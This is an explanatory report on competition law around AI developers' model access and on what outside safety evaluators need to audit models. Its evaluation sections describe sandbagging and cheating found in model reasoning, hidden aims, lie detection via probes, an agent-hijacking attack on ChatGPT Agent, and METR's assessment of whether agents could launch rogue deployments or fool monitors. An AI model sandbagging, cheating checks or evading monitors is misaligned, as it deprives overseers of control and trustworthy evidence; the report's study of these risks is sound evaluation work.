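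Builders can also limit usage on their plans. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Cursor's $200 plan included $400 of usage for programs and scripts, which can be profitable if many customers don't use it all. OpenCode launched a $200 plan within days of the January block. The price gap between a plan and the API may or may not break competition law, depending on the legal test for a margin squeeze, which covers more than one month's bill.

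OpenAI's partners can avoid most of the problem, because the customer's ChatGPT plan pays for the tokens and the partner needs to charge only for its software. But they depend on limits that OpenAI sets. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reported in November that the company was about to merge the ChatGPT and Codex allowances and had not said how large the combined allowance would be.

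## Judging harm to competition

A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude buys its main input from a competitor. Anthropic earns money when the company uses more tokens, but also when the company's customers switch to Claude Code. Whether Anthropic gains by treating the company badly depends on which earns it more.

### When favouring its own product pays

Let m be the developer's monthly profit on the API tokens an outside tool uses to serve one customer, and let M be its monthly profit if that customer uses the developer's own product instead. M is usually larger because the developer also earns the markup that the outside tool charged on the tokens.

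Suppose the developer gives the outside tool worse access. A share d of the tool's customers move to the developer's product. Another share, l, end up on a different company's model, either because they leave or because the tool switches models. Everyone else stays put. For each original customer, the developer's profit changes by

d(M − m) − l × m

The figures below are invented, with m at $30 and M at $50.

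| What the developer does | d | l | Change in profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the tool off; no other model is as good | 80% | 20% | +$10.00 |
| Cuts the tool off; several models are as good | 15% | 85% | −$22.50 |
| Supplies new models a month late; switching is hard | 5% | 2% | +$0.40 |
| Supplies new models a month late; switching is easy | 5% | 10% | −$2.00 |

A complete cut-off is profitable only if d exceeds m/M, here 60%. That is unlikely when the tool already offers Claude, GPT and Gemini side by side, since it can lose one and keep most of its customers. Open-weight models, even somewhat worse ones, also protect the tool, because no developer can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Switching costs weaken these protections. If a tool's prompts are tuned to one model, or it stores reasoning in encrypted blocks that only one developer can read, its maker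 will accept worse treatment before switching.

Small disadvantages seem a more realistic worry than complete cut-offs. A developer that cuts off a tool maker does so visibly and risks losing all of that customer's API business, while few tool makers will rebuild their product over a month's delay. OpenAI's delays of up to 27 days for its Codex models are consistent with this incentive, but also with an ordinary staged launch.

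If the developer's chips are fully booked, it loses almost no API revenue by refusing a customer, because it can sell the same tokens to someone else. But the refusal can damage its reputation, since every other API customer can see what happened and may start moving work elsewhere.

An old objection, associated with economists at the University of Chicago, is that a monopolist doesn't need to drive out the companies it supplies, since it can profit by charging them more. The objection is weaker here because a developer with public API prices can't easily raise them for rivals alone, and because it may want the rivals' users for the data they generate as well as their fees.

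### Will developers stop selling their best models?

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that more competition among models could make developers less willing to sell them. One or two companies that are far ahead can sell tokens at a high markup, but the markup disappears when five to seven companies are roughly level. The profit then goes to whoever makes the best products or owns the computing power. A developer with a narrow lead might therefore do best by keeping its newest model for its own products.

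Comparable models made a cut-off expensive in the table because the API profit, m, was still $30. If price competition reduces m to $5 and M stays at $50, a cut-off pays once more than 10% of customers move to the developer's product. The 15% in the second row would then be enough, and the loss of $22.50 would become a gain of $2.50.

But competition would probably reduce product profits too, since rival tools could buy cheap tokens from another developer. If M also falls by $25, the same cut-off loses $1.25 per customer. So the argument depends on product profits lasting after model profits disappear. Big Technology expects this because established software companies are struggling with old products and slow organisations. That seems plausible for a product that only the newest model can run, but less so for coding tools, which already have several strong competitors.

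Keeping the best models back would also cost a developer much of its API revenue, which would be especially unwelcome before a stock-market listing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". The investor Martin Casado, however, had predicted in April 2026 that only the models' creators would before long have the most powerful ones, and that everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions.

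Both men have a stake in the question. Altman's company sells API access, and The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* points out that Casado sits on the board of Cursor, which buys from Anthropic and competes with Claude Code. Events since then don't fully support either man's view. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex and the API on the same day in November, while Anthropic has disclosed internal models that it doesn't plan to sell widely. Altman's statement doesn't bind OpenAI, but its API contracts would if they promised new models within a fixed time of their release in Codex.

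### Windsurf, OpenAI and Figma

Windsurf sold a coding tool that offered models from several developers. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity and had received less than five days' notice. Windsurf also had no direct access to Claude 4 when the model launched, although, according to The American Bazaar, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 with their own Anthropic keys.

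Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf as the main reason for cutting its access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity, which is a real constraint but doesn't explain why Windsurf lost access and other customers didn't. The purchase fell through in July. Cognition, which makes Devin, bought Windsurf instead and announced that Claude was available in it again.

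Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that August. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic did so after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code before GPT-5's launch. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms against building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival systems was "industry standard" and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

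Both accounts could be true, because the companies disagreed about where benchmarking ends and product development begins. The harm to OpenAI was probably small, since it has strong models of its own. The same term could do more harm to a start-up that has only other companies' models to help it train its own.

The Figma dispute was mainly about information. Anthropic launched Claude Design, a visual design tool, on 17 April 2026, and Figma's shares fell about 7% that day. The Decoder, citing The Information, says Anthropic had asked Figma and Canva to be partners weeks earlier, then expanded the product just before release until it competed with theirs. Figma pulled out. Its chief executive, Dylan Field, said at a private event that Anthropic's people "were not consistently candid in their communications", according to Upstarts Media.

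Mike Krieger, who co-led the Anthropic team behind Claude Design, had resigned from Figma's board three days before the announcement. He may have had a legal reason to leave, because section 8 of the US Clayton Act limits when a person can serve as a director or officer of two competing companies. These facts don't show that he or anyone else at Anthropic used Figma's confidential plans, and Field spoke well of him personally.

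Anthropic does not seem to have built Claude Design on a model that Figma lacked. Valiukas recorded the product's network traffic and found a long prompt, 55 tools and a second agent that checked the work. He concluded in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* that there was "no secret model". Network traffic can't prove which model weights produced the responses, but the prompt and tools can explain most of what the product does, and Figma could have written its own.

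Competition lawyers would treat these cases differently from one another. Windsurf and OpenAI complained of a refusal to supply, in which a company loses an input altogether. A supplier can also favour its own product while still serving a rival, as with early releases for Codex and Claude plans that cost less to use in Claude Code than in a rival harness. A developer can misuse a customer's information even if the customer has the same access as the developer's own team.

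### American law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies only to companies that have monopoly power or are dangerously close to it. When an appeals court ruled against Microsoft in 2001, Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. No court has found a model developer to be comparably dominant. The Decoder reports that Claude Code passed both Cursor and GitHub Copilot in revenue, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue overtook OpenAI's, reaching nearly $50 billion. Those figures show a lead over a very large competitor, not a monopoly. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp, warned that developers could "stomp their customers" if the model race had just one winner.

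A plaintiff could argue for a narrower market, such as access to Claude for companies that have built their business around it. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed such a claim about spare parts for Kodak's copiers. The plaintiff would have to show that customers couldn't have foreseen the problem and can't now leave at a reasonable cost.

Even a monopolist has no general duty to help its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), customers of a rival phone company complained that Verizon gave the rival poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and described an earlier case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), as near the outer limit of liability. In that case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint lift ticket that it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell the smaller company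 its tickets, even at the retail price. Verizon, by contrast, had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, and the services they wanted were not something it sold to the public.

A developer that has never offered an endpoint to outsiders is in Verizon's position. Windsurf's case looks more like Aspen's, because Anthropic had sold Windsurf access and continued to sell access to similar companies. But Anthropic was not a monopolist, and Windsurf's users could still buy Claude at the ordinary API price, which is roughly the kind of ordinary-price sale the ski company had refused.

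*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) is closer on the facts. While developing Windows 95, Microsoft shared some interfaces with outside software makers, including the maker of the word processor WordPerfect, and then withdrew them. The appeals court ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profits to exclude a rival. Oddly, this makes a cut-off that is profitable immediately, as in the first row of the table, harder to challenge than one that loses money at first.

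The strongest American precedent for opening private interfaces is the 2002 final judgment that followed the 2001 ruling. It ordered Microsoft to disclose the interfaces and documentation that its own middleware used to work with Windows. Middleware meant programs such as Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player, on which other software could be built. For a major new version of its middleware, Microsoft had to disclose them no later than the last major test release. The judgment did not cover Office, Microsoft's best-known application, and the obligations expired in 2011.

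A similar order against OpenAI would have required it to document the ChatGPT endpoint that Codex used in November 2025. It might not have required OpenAI to share an exclusive model, because in the Microsoft case outside companies already had the same Windows as Microsoft's own teams and lacked only documentation for parts of it. A court would also have to find a violation before issuing such an order.

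### European law

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A company can be dominant without being close to a monopoly. EU courts usually presume dominance above a market share of 50%, and the Commission, which enforces the rule, is unlikely to find dominance below 40%. To count as dominant, an AI developer would still need a much clearer lead than any has shown so far.

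The EU's own Microsoft case concerned servers. The Commission found in 2004 that Microsoft had withheld information that rival server software needed to work with Windows PCs as well as Microsoft's servers did. It ordered disclosure and fined the company €497 million, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision on interoperability in 2007. Refusing such information was an abuse because

- rivals could not compete viably without it,
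- the refusal risked eliminating effective competition,
- it held back technical development that customers wanted, and
- Microsoft had no objective justification.

Most outside coding tools would fail on the first point. Cursor, for example, competes well without Codex's endpoint and does not have to use OpenAI's models.

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made some claims about refused access easier to prove. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform it built for outsiders, even when that access isn't indispensable. A public API is arguably such a platform, but a server that a developer built only for its own application probably isn't. OpenAI would find it harder to make that argument about the Codex endpoint,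 because it lets other tools use that endpoint.

Withdrawing access is also legally riskier than never granting it. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that challenging a first refusal generally requires proof that access is indispensable, while regulators can more easily meet the threshold when a company withdraws existing access. This gives developers a perverse incentive to keep an interface closed from the start.

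The two legal systems differ most on margin squeezes, in which a supplier leaves too small a margin between its wholesale and retail prices for a rival to survive. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a squeeze can be an abuse in itself. The usual test is whether the dominant company's own retail business would make a profit if it had to pay the wholesale price. For Claude Code, applying the test means calculating the cost of all subscribers' usage at API prices, including the discounts for cached text, and adding the cost of running the product.

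This test uses the developer's own customers, so a rival can't prove a margin squeeze by pointing to unusually heavy users of its own product. If API charges alone exceeded the plan price, the court would treat harm to rivals as likely. If they were lower, a regulator would have to show that the remaining margin was too thin. In the United States, *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) rules out the claim unless the company had a duty to sell at wholesale or its retail price is predatory, meaning below cost with a prospect of recovering the losses later.

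Information from customers gets more specific protection. Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms, prohibits those platforms from using non-public data generated by business users to compete with them. That would prevent an AI developer from using API data to see which of a customer's features are used most and then copy them. However, the rule covers only services that the European Commission has designated. For other services, an API customer depends mainly on its contract and trade secret law.

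### The Digital Markets Act and Android

The DMA lists the types of service it covers, including operating systems, search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but AI models are not a separate type. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Google's designated services, which include Search, Android and Chrome but not Gemini. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a designated service. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which resell models, so the list of designated services may have changed.

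The Act can still reach AI products through the platforms they run on. Article 6(7) requires the company behind a designated operating system to give outsiders free and effective access to the same features as its own services. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how this applies to 11 Android features. Google must let rival assistants respond to a spoken wake word, see what is on the screen, act inside other apps and run in the background, as Gemini can. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets a general deadline of 1 August 2027, but allows an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. When Google adds a function to any of these features, it must make it available to rivals at the same time as to its own services.

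One of the 11 comes very close to privileged model access. Android phones contain small Gemini Nano models that apps can use without an internet connection. Rivals will be guaranteed the same access as Google's own services, including the same performance. The guarantee covers models that are part of Android and that Google has already opened to outside apps, but not the much larger Gemini models on Google's servers.

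The final text is weaker on undocumented interfaces than the April draft. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the draft would have let outside apps use the same privileged interfaces as AICore, Android's software for running models on the phone, or equivalent ones. The final version entitles them to the same functions, except those available only to internal parts of the operating system. An outsider can call a named interface and compare the results, but it is harder to check whether two products have "the same functions".

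*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the economics think tank Bruegel, called the draft plan "a substantive and well-targeted intervention". Google asked the General Court on 28 September to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case rests on Article 102, not the DMA. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving Meta AI as the only one available there. In March 2026 Meta readmitted them for a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days.

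The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. If that reasoning is upheld, a dominant developer couldn't avoid a refusal case by offering access at a price no rival could afford. The findings are provisional, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. This is only the second time it has imposed interim measures under the current rules.

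Meta objected that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) quotes the company calling the order "regulatory over-reach". Meta's point about who benefits is fair, but the order also covers small companies such as the maker of the assistant Poke. Meta's appeal has been before the General Court since August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May.

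OpenAI controls access to its own models, but in this case it was an outsider. Meta's power came from WhatsApp's many users, not the quality of its AI, so the case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have to open one of its own endpoints.

### What regulators have found

No authority in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to have ruled on whether a developer may give its own products better access to the models it runs on its servers. Regulators have mostly looked at the businesses that supply computing power to developers or bring AI products to users.

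*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report published in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It raised concerns about access to computing power, the cost of changing cloud provider and the flow of sensitive information. The report made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and the internal documents it used go only to September 2024.

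Some of its details show how an investment can lead to privileged access. At least one cloud company could see its partner's API and customer counts and tracked its partner's weekly revenue. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A cloud company wrote internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. According to its cloud partner, one developer intended to prioritize deployment on the partner's platform over its own services. Comparing only Codex and the public API would miss an arrangement like that.

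The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for companies to which it gives "strategic market status". Apple and Google already have this status for their mobile platforms, and Google also has it for search. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving it to Microsoft for its business software, according to *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The investigation includes Microsoft's assistant Copilot, and the CMA has asked whether bundling, default settings and poor interoperability limit customers' choices. The legal deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027. For phones, the CMA promises only to monitor the adoption of AI and consider whether to act, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*.

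The American investigations also cover other parts of the industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for nearly $13 billion. That case could affect the arithmetic above, because outside builders have less protection against a cut-off if open-weight models become harder to get or to run on other companies' chips. Bologa also quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through prices, computing power or technical integration.

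The National Law Review predicts that future cases will use familiar theories, such as bundling, defaults and self-preferencing. That seems likely, and if so, proving market power and harm will be harder than finding a law that covers AI.

### Safety as a legal defence

A developer accused of excluding rivals will often say that it restricted access for safety, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. American courts have little sympathy for the general argument that competition is itself dangerous. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

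That case concerned an agreement among competitors. For a single monopolist, courts follow the approach of the 2001 Microsoft appeal. If the plaintiff shows harm to competition, the company can offer a legitimate reason for its conduct. The plaintiff can then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs it. Specific technical reasons can succeed. For example, the court accepted Microsoft's technical explanation for why Windows sometimes ignored the user's choice of default browser, because the government had not rebutted it. The 2002 judgment also let Microsoft withhold details that would compromise the security of systems such as antivirus and encryption software.

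A separate risk is that a court may see shared safety programmes as agreements among competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* discusses Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of companies exclusive access to Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. According to an analysis it cites, the arrangement could break the Sherman Act's rule against such agreements. A court could find a violation if the effect on competition was unreasonable, even if the safety reason was sincere. In September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

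EU law accepts security reasons but limits who may decide on them. In *Hilti* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns argued that it had excluded rivals' nails because they were unsafe. The court said that public authorities enforce product safety law, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous. In the Android Auto case, Google could have justified refusing access by showing that it would compromise the platform's security or was technically impossible. The Commission rejected Meta's technical defence over WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

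*Hilti* is an imperfect precedent for AI models. Public authorities had rules for nails, but much of the testing of dangerous AI capabilities still happens inside the companies that build the models. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that nobody else will restrict access if it doesn't.

Article 6(7) of the DMA lets a company protect the integrity of its system only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the company has to justify them. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said a company can't exclude outsiders merely because it doesn't trust them. For Android, the Commission has allowed Google to require certification before a rival assistant can use five of the most sensitive features, including the ability to operate other apps. Google must publish the final criteria by 1 May 2027, and each application for certification must be answered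 within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer objects that this lets Google certify its own competitors under vague standards, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. These are real weaknesses, but an assistant that can operate every app on a phone could do great damage if someone hijacked it. Certification by a body that Google doesn't control would protect users with less danger to competition.

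By the same reasoning, OpenAI could easily defend its one-day delay in releasing GPT-5.5 through the API. Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Security would be harder to defend if Anthropic refused the same terms to the maker of a rival scanner.

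## What outside safety evaluators need and what they get

A developer that restricts a model for safety reasons usually holds most of the evidence about how dangerous the model is. Outside evaluators can check that evidence only as far as their access allows. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Researchers have since tried to work out what else evaluators need, which depends on the claim they want to check.

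| Claim | Access it needs | What a test through the public API misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | A version that doesn't refuse, fine-tuning, a good harness and a generous budget | Skills behind refusals, and skills the model withholds during tests |
| The model's reasoning contains no hidden aim | Raw chain of thought, and ideally the model's activations | Whatever the summary of the reasoning leaves out |
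| The safeguards stop determined misuse | The safeguards in use, the same model without them, and permission to attack | Whether a safeguard worked or the model simply didn't know the answer |
| The product behaves safely | The real harness, with its tools, logins and hidden instructions | Faults in the software around the model |
| The company's own use of AI is under control | Unreleased models, monitoring records, internal data and staff | Almost everything |

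### Dangerous capability

Suppose a model correctly answers 20 of 100 hard questions about laboratory biology through the public API. It may be able to answer only those 20, or it may be able to answer 70 but refuse 50 of them. An evaluator can tell which only by testing a version that doesn't refuse. With Claude Fable, some of the correct answers might come from the older model that answers flagged requests.

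Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test what a model could do if someone stole its weights. That person could train the refusals away or teach the model the missing step of a task, and testing the model as sold gives little evidence of what the altered model could do. Fine-tuning can also sometimes restore a skill the model is withholding, which makes it a check on sandbagging.

Evaluators can also look for sandbagging in the chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning during METR's pre-release tests. The review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to what METR called an assurance checklist made METR more confident that the scores weren't misleading. A tester with an ordinary API key would have had the scores without either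 check.

An evaluator also needs to know which version of the model it has. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, had received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. Having both is useful because testers who get only the final version may have just a few days before launch. If a developer shares only an early checkpoint, it can truthfully claim outside testing for a model it later changed, as METR's test of a stronger early version of Mythos 5.2 illustrates.

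### Hidden reasoning

Codex users see a summary of the model's chain of thought. The summary is good enough for following the work, but it can easily omit a sentence that an evaluator needs, such as a plan to make the checks pass without fixing the bug, or a remark that the task looks like a test. The final answer may look the same whether or not the chain of thought contained such a sentence.

Developers have a sound commercial reason to hide the full text of a model's reasoning, since a competitor could train on it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that outsiders can already use ordinary API access to distil a leading model, and raw reasoning would presumably make this easier. But an evaluator only needs to read the reasoning under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusions, so the developer wouldn't have to show the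 reasoning to everyone.

As a result, the public can't check how the evaluator interpreted the evidence. When METR reported on GPT-5, OpenAI had it remove some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR staff member Sato listed everything METR had removed, including details of the checklist, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. Such a list takes little effort to write and is valuable because readers who can't see the extracts still learn what kind of evidence is missing.

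Even the raw text is incomplete evidence, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer. Some evaluators therefore want the model's activations too.

### What access to the internals adds

Goyal and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources: how far the probe could see into the model (ℓ), how many queries it could make (n), and how many parameters the probe itself had (p). For every combination they recorded

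P(ℓ, n, p) = the best audit result from any probe design they tried

Combinations of access with the same P lie on a level curve. If 1,000 queries without access to internals gave the same P as 200 queries with access to one hidden layer, an evaluator could accept either offer. If no number of queries alone could match the result with internals, the developer could not offer extra queries as an equivalent substitute.

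They ran three experiments:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access.
- **Manipulated answers.** The probe had to detect when a developer reported a model's answer to a different input instead of its real answer. Here access was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most.
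- **Lies.** The probe had to separate lies from honest replies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Opening a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and additional data and computing power helped modestly.

In practice, an evaluator would be looking for kinds of lies it hadn't seen before. Goyal and colleagues tested this and found that deeper access didn't always improve the result, though a larger probe did.

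The experiments are more a guide to negotiation than a measurement of Claude or GPT. Two of them used small classifiers, and a better probe might have got more out of the same access. Earlier results are mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed. They also cite a comparison in which probes of model internals were only slightly better than black-box methods at detecting deception. It seems clear that extra queries can compensate for shallow access on statistical questions, but they are a poor substitute if the evaluator suspects that the model's answers aren't genuine.

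### Safeguards and finished products

To measure a safeguard, an evaluator has to compare results with and without it. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model with safeguards and gets six useful answers. If the same model without safeguards gives 600 useful answers, the safeguards blocked 99% of them. If it gives only eight, the model could rarely answer such requests anyway, and the safeguards have hardly been tested. An evaluator with access only to the public API would see six useful answers in both cases.

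The UK AI Security Institute could make this comparison in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the institute model variants with some protections lifted, internal policy documents, and access to its monitoring models and their chains of thought. The two teams met weekly. The institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with changes ranging from policy enforcement to retraining. Regular contact like this probably improves the fixes, as Anthropic also found in its work with the British and American government testers. It also makes the evaluator something like a colleague of the developer, which is a reason to have other evaluators who work less closely with it.

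Some dangers exist only in the finished product. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and that CAISI then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The team first thought that other protections in the product would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

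A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the attack needed the product's remote computer and the user's logins to other websites. More generally, Vadlamani and colleagues say that failures often come from how a system's parts fit together. To find out whether Codex is safe, an evaluator should therefore test Codex itself, with any instructions OpenAI's server adds, rather than a home-made agent on the same model.

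### What four companies opened to METR

The last claim in the table concerns what AI agents do inside the company that builds them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside attempt so far to check this claim. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and prepared the public version.

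METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down. It expected that within months agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust.

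Public models would have supported only part of this conclusion. METR could have used them to estimate the means, though probably for weaker models than those the staff were using. The raw reasoning gave better evidence about motive. Opportunity depends on a company's own permissions and monitoring, which outsiders can't see. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic that same spring, testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR judged that models of the time would have found it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. METR also lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, published in October.

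The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR was frank about the weaknesses of the arrangement:

- Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information. A fifth company could have taken part and withdrawn, and readers wouldn't know.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
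- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR needs good relations with the companies, and it said this had affected the design and some of its judgements. The report is therefore good evidence about the industry in early 2026 but of little help in judging which of the four companies manages its agents best.

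### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its next large assessment, METR studied one company, Anthropic, in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If it is, dangerous capabilities could appear before safety work is ready for them.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, the number of staff, surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with important employees. Two of Anthropic's own specialists on the subject met METR frequently. In a small number of cases, Anthropic considered the information too sensitive to share.

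The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, 12 months brings as much progress as about 23 months did before, or 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies these as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, and an older model from 2022.

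The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval. The unreleased models probably matter more for the shape of the trend, because the newer ones make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with the Mythos class and otherwise progressed at the old pace. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue exactly that.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the index. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They estimated, again with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase over the old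 rate, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times that rate without AI.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and did not yet make the main contributions alone.

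METR listed reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI's tasks have answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. On the other hand, METR noted that some growth rates had risen again recently and that AECI had sometimes understated growth in practical effects. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more information arrived.

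### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on that material.

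METR acknowledged that readers now have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. This is a bigger problem than with GPT-5, where the missing passages didn't affect the conclusions. The evidence at Anthropic was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same documents might reasonably have reached a different number.

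Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

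The safety reason for the redactions is credible for details of training methods, since a competitor could copy them, but the commercial reason explains the redactions just as well. In Anthropic's favour, it let METR publish the awkward conclusion that the company had roughly doubled its pace, although its chief executive had called for slower progress in September.

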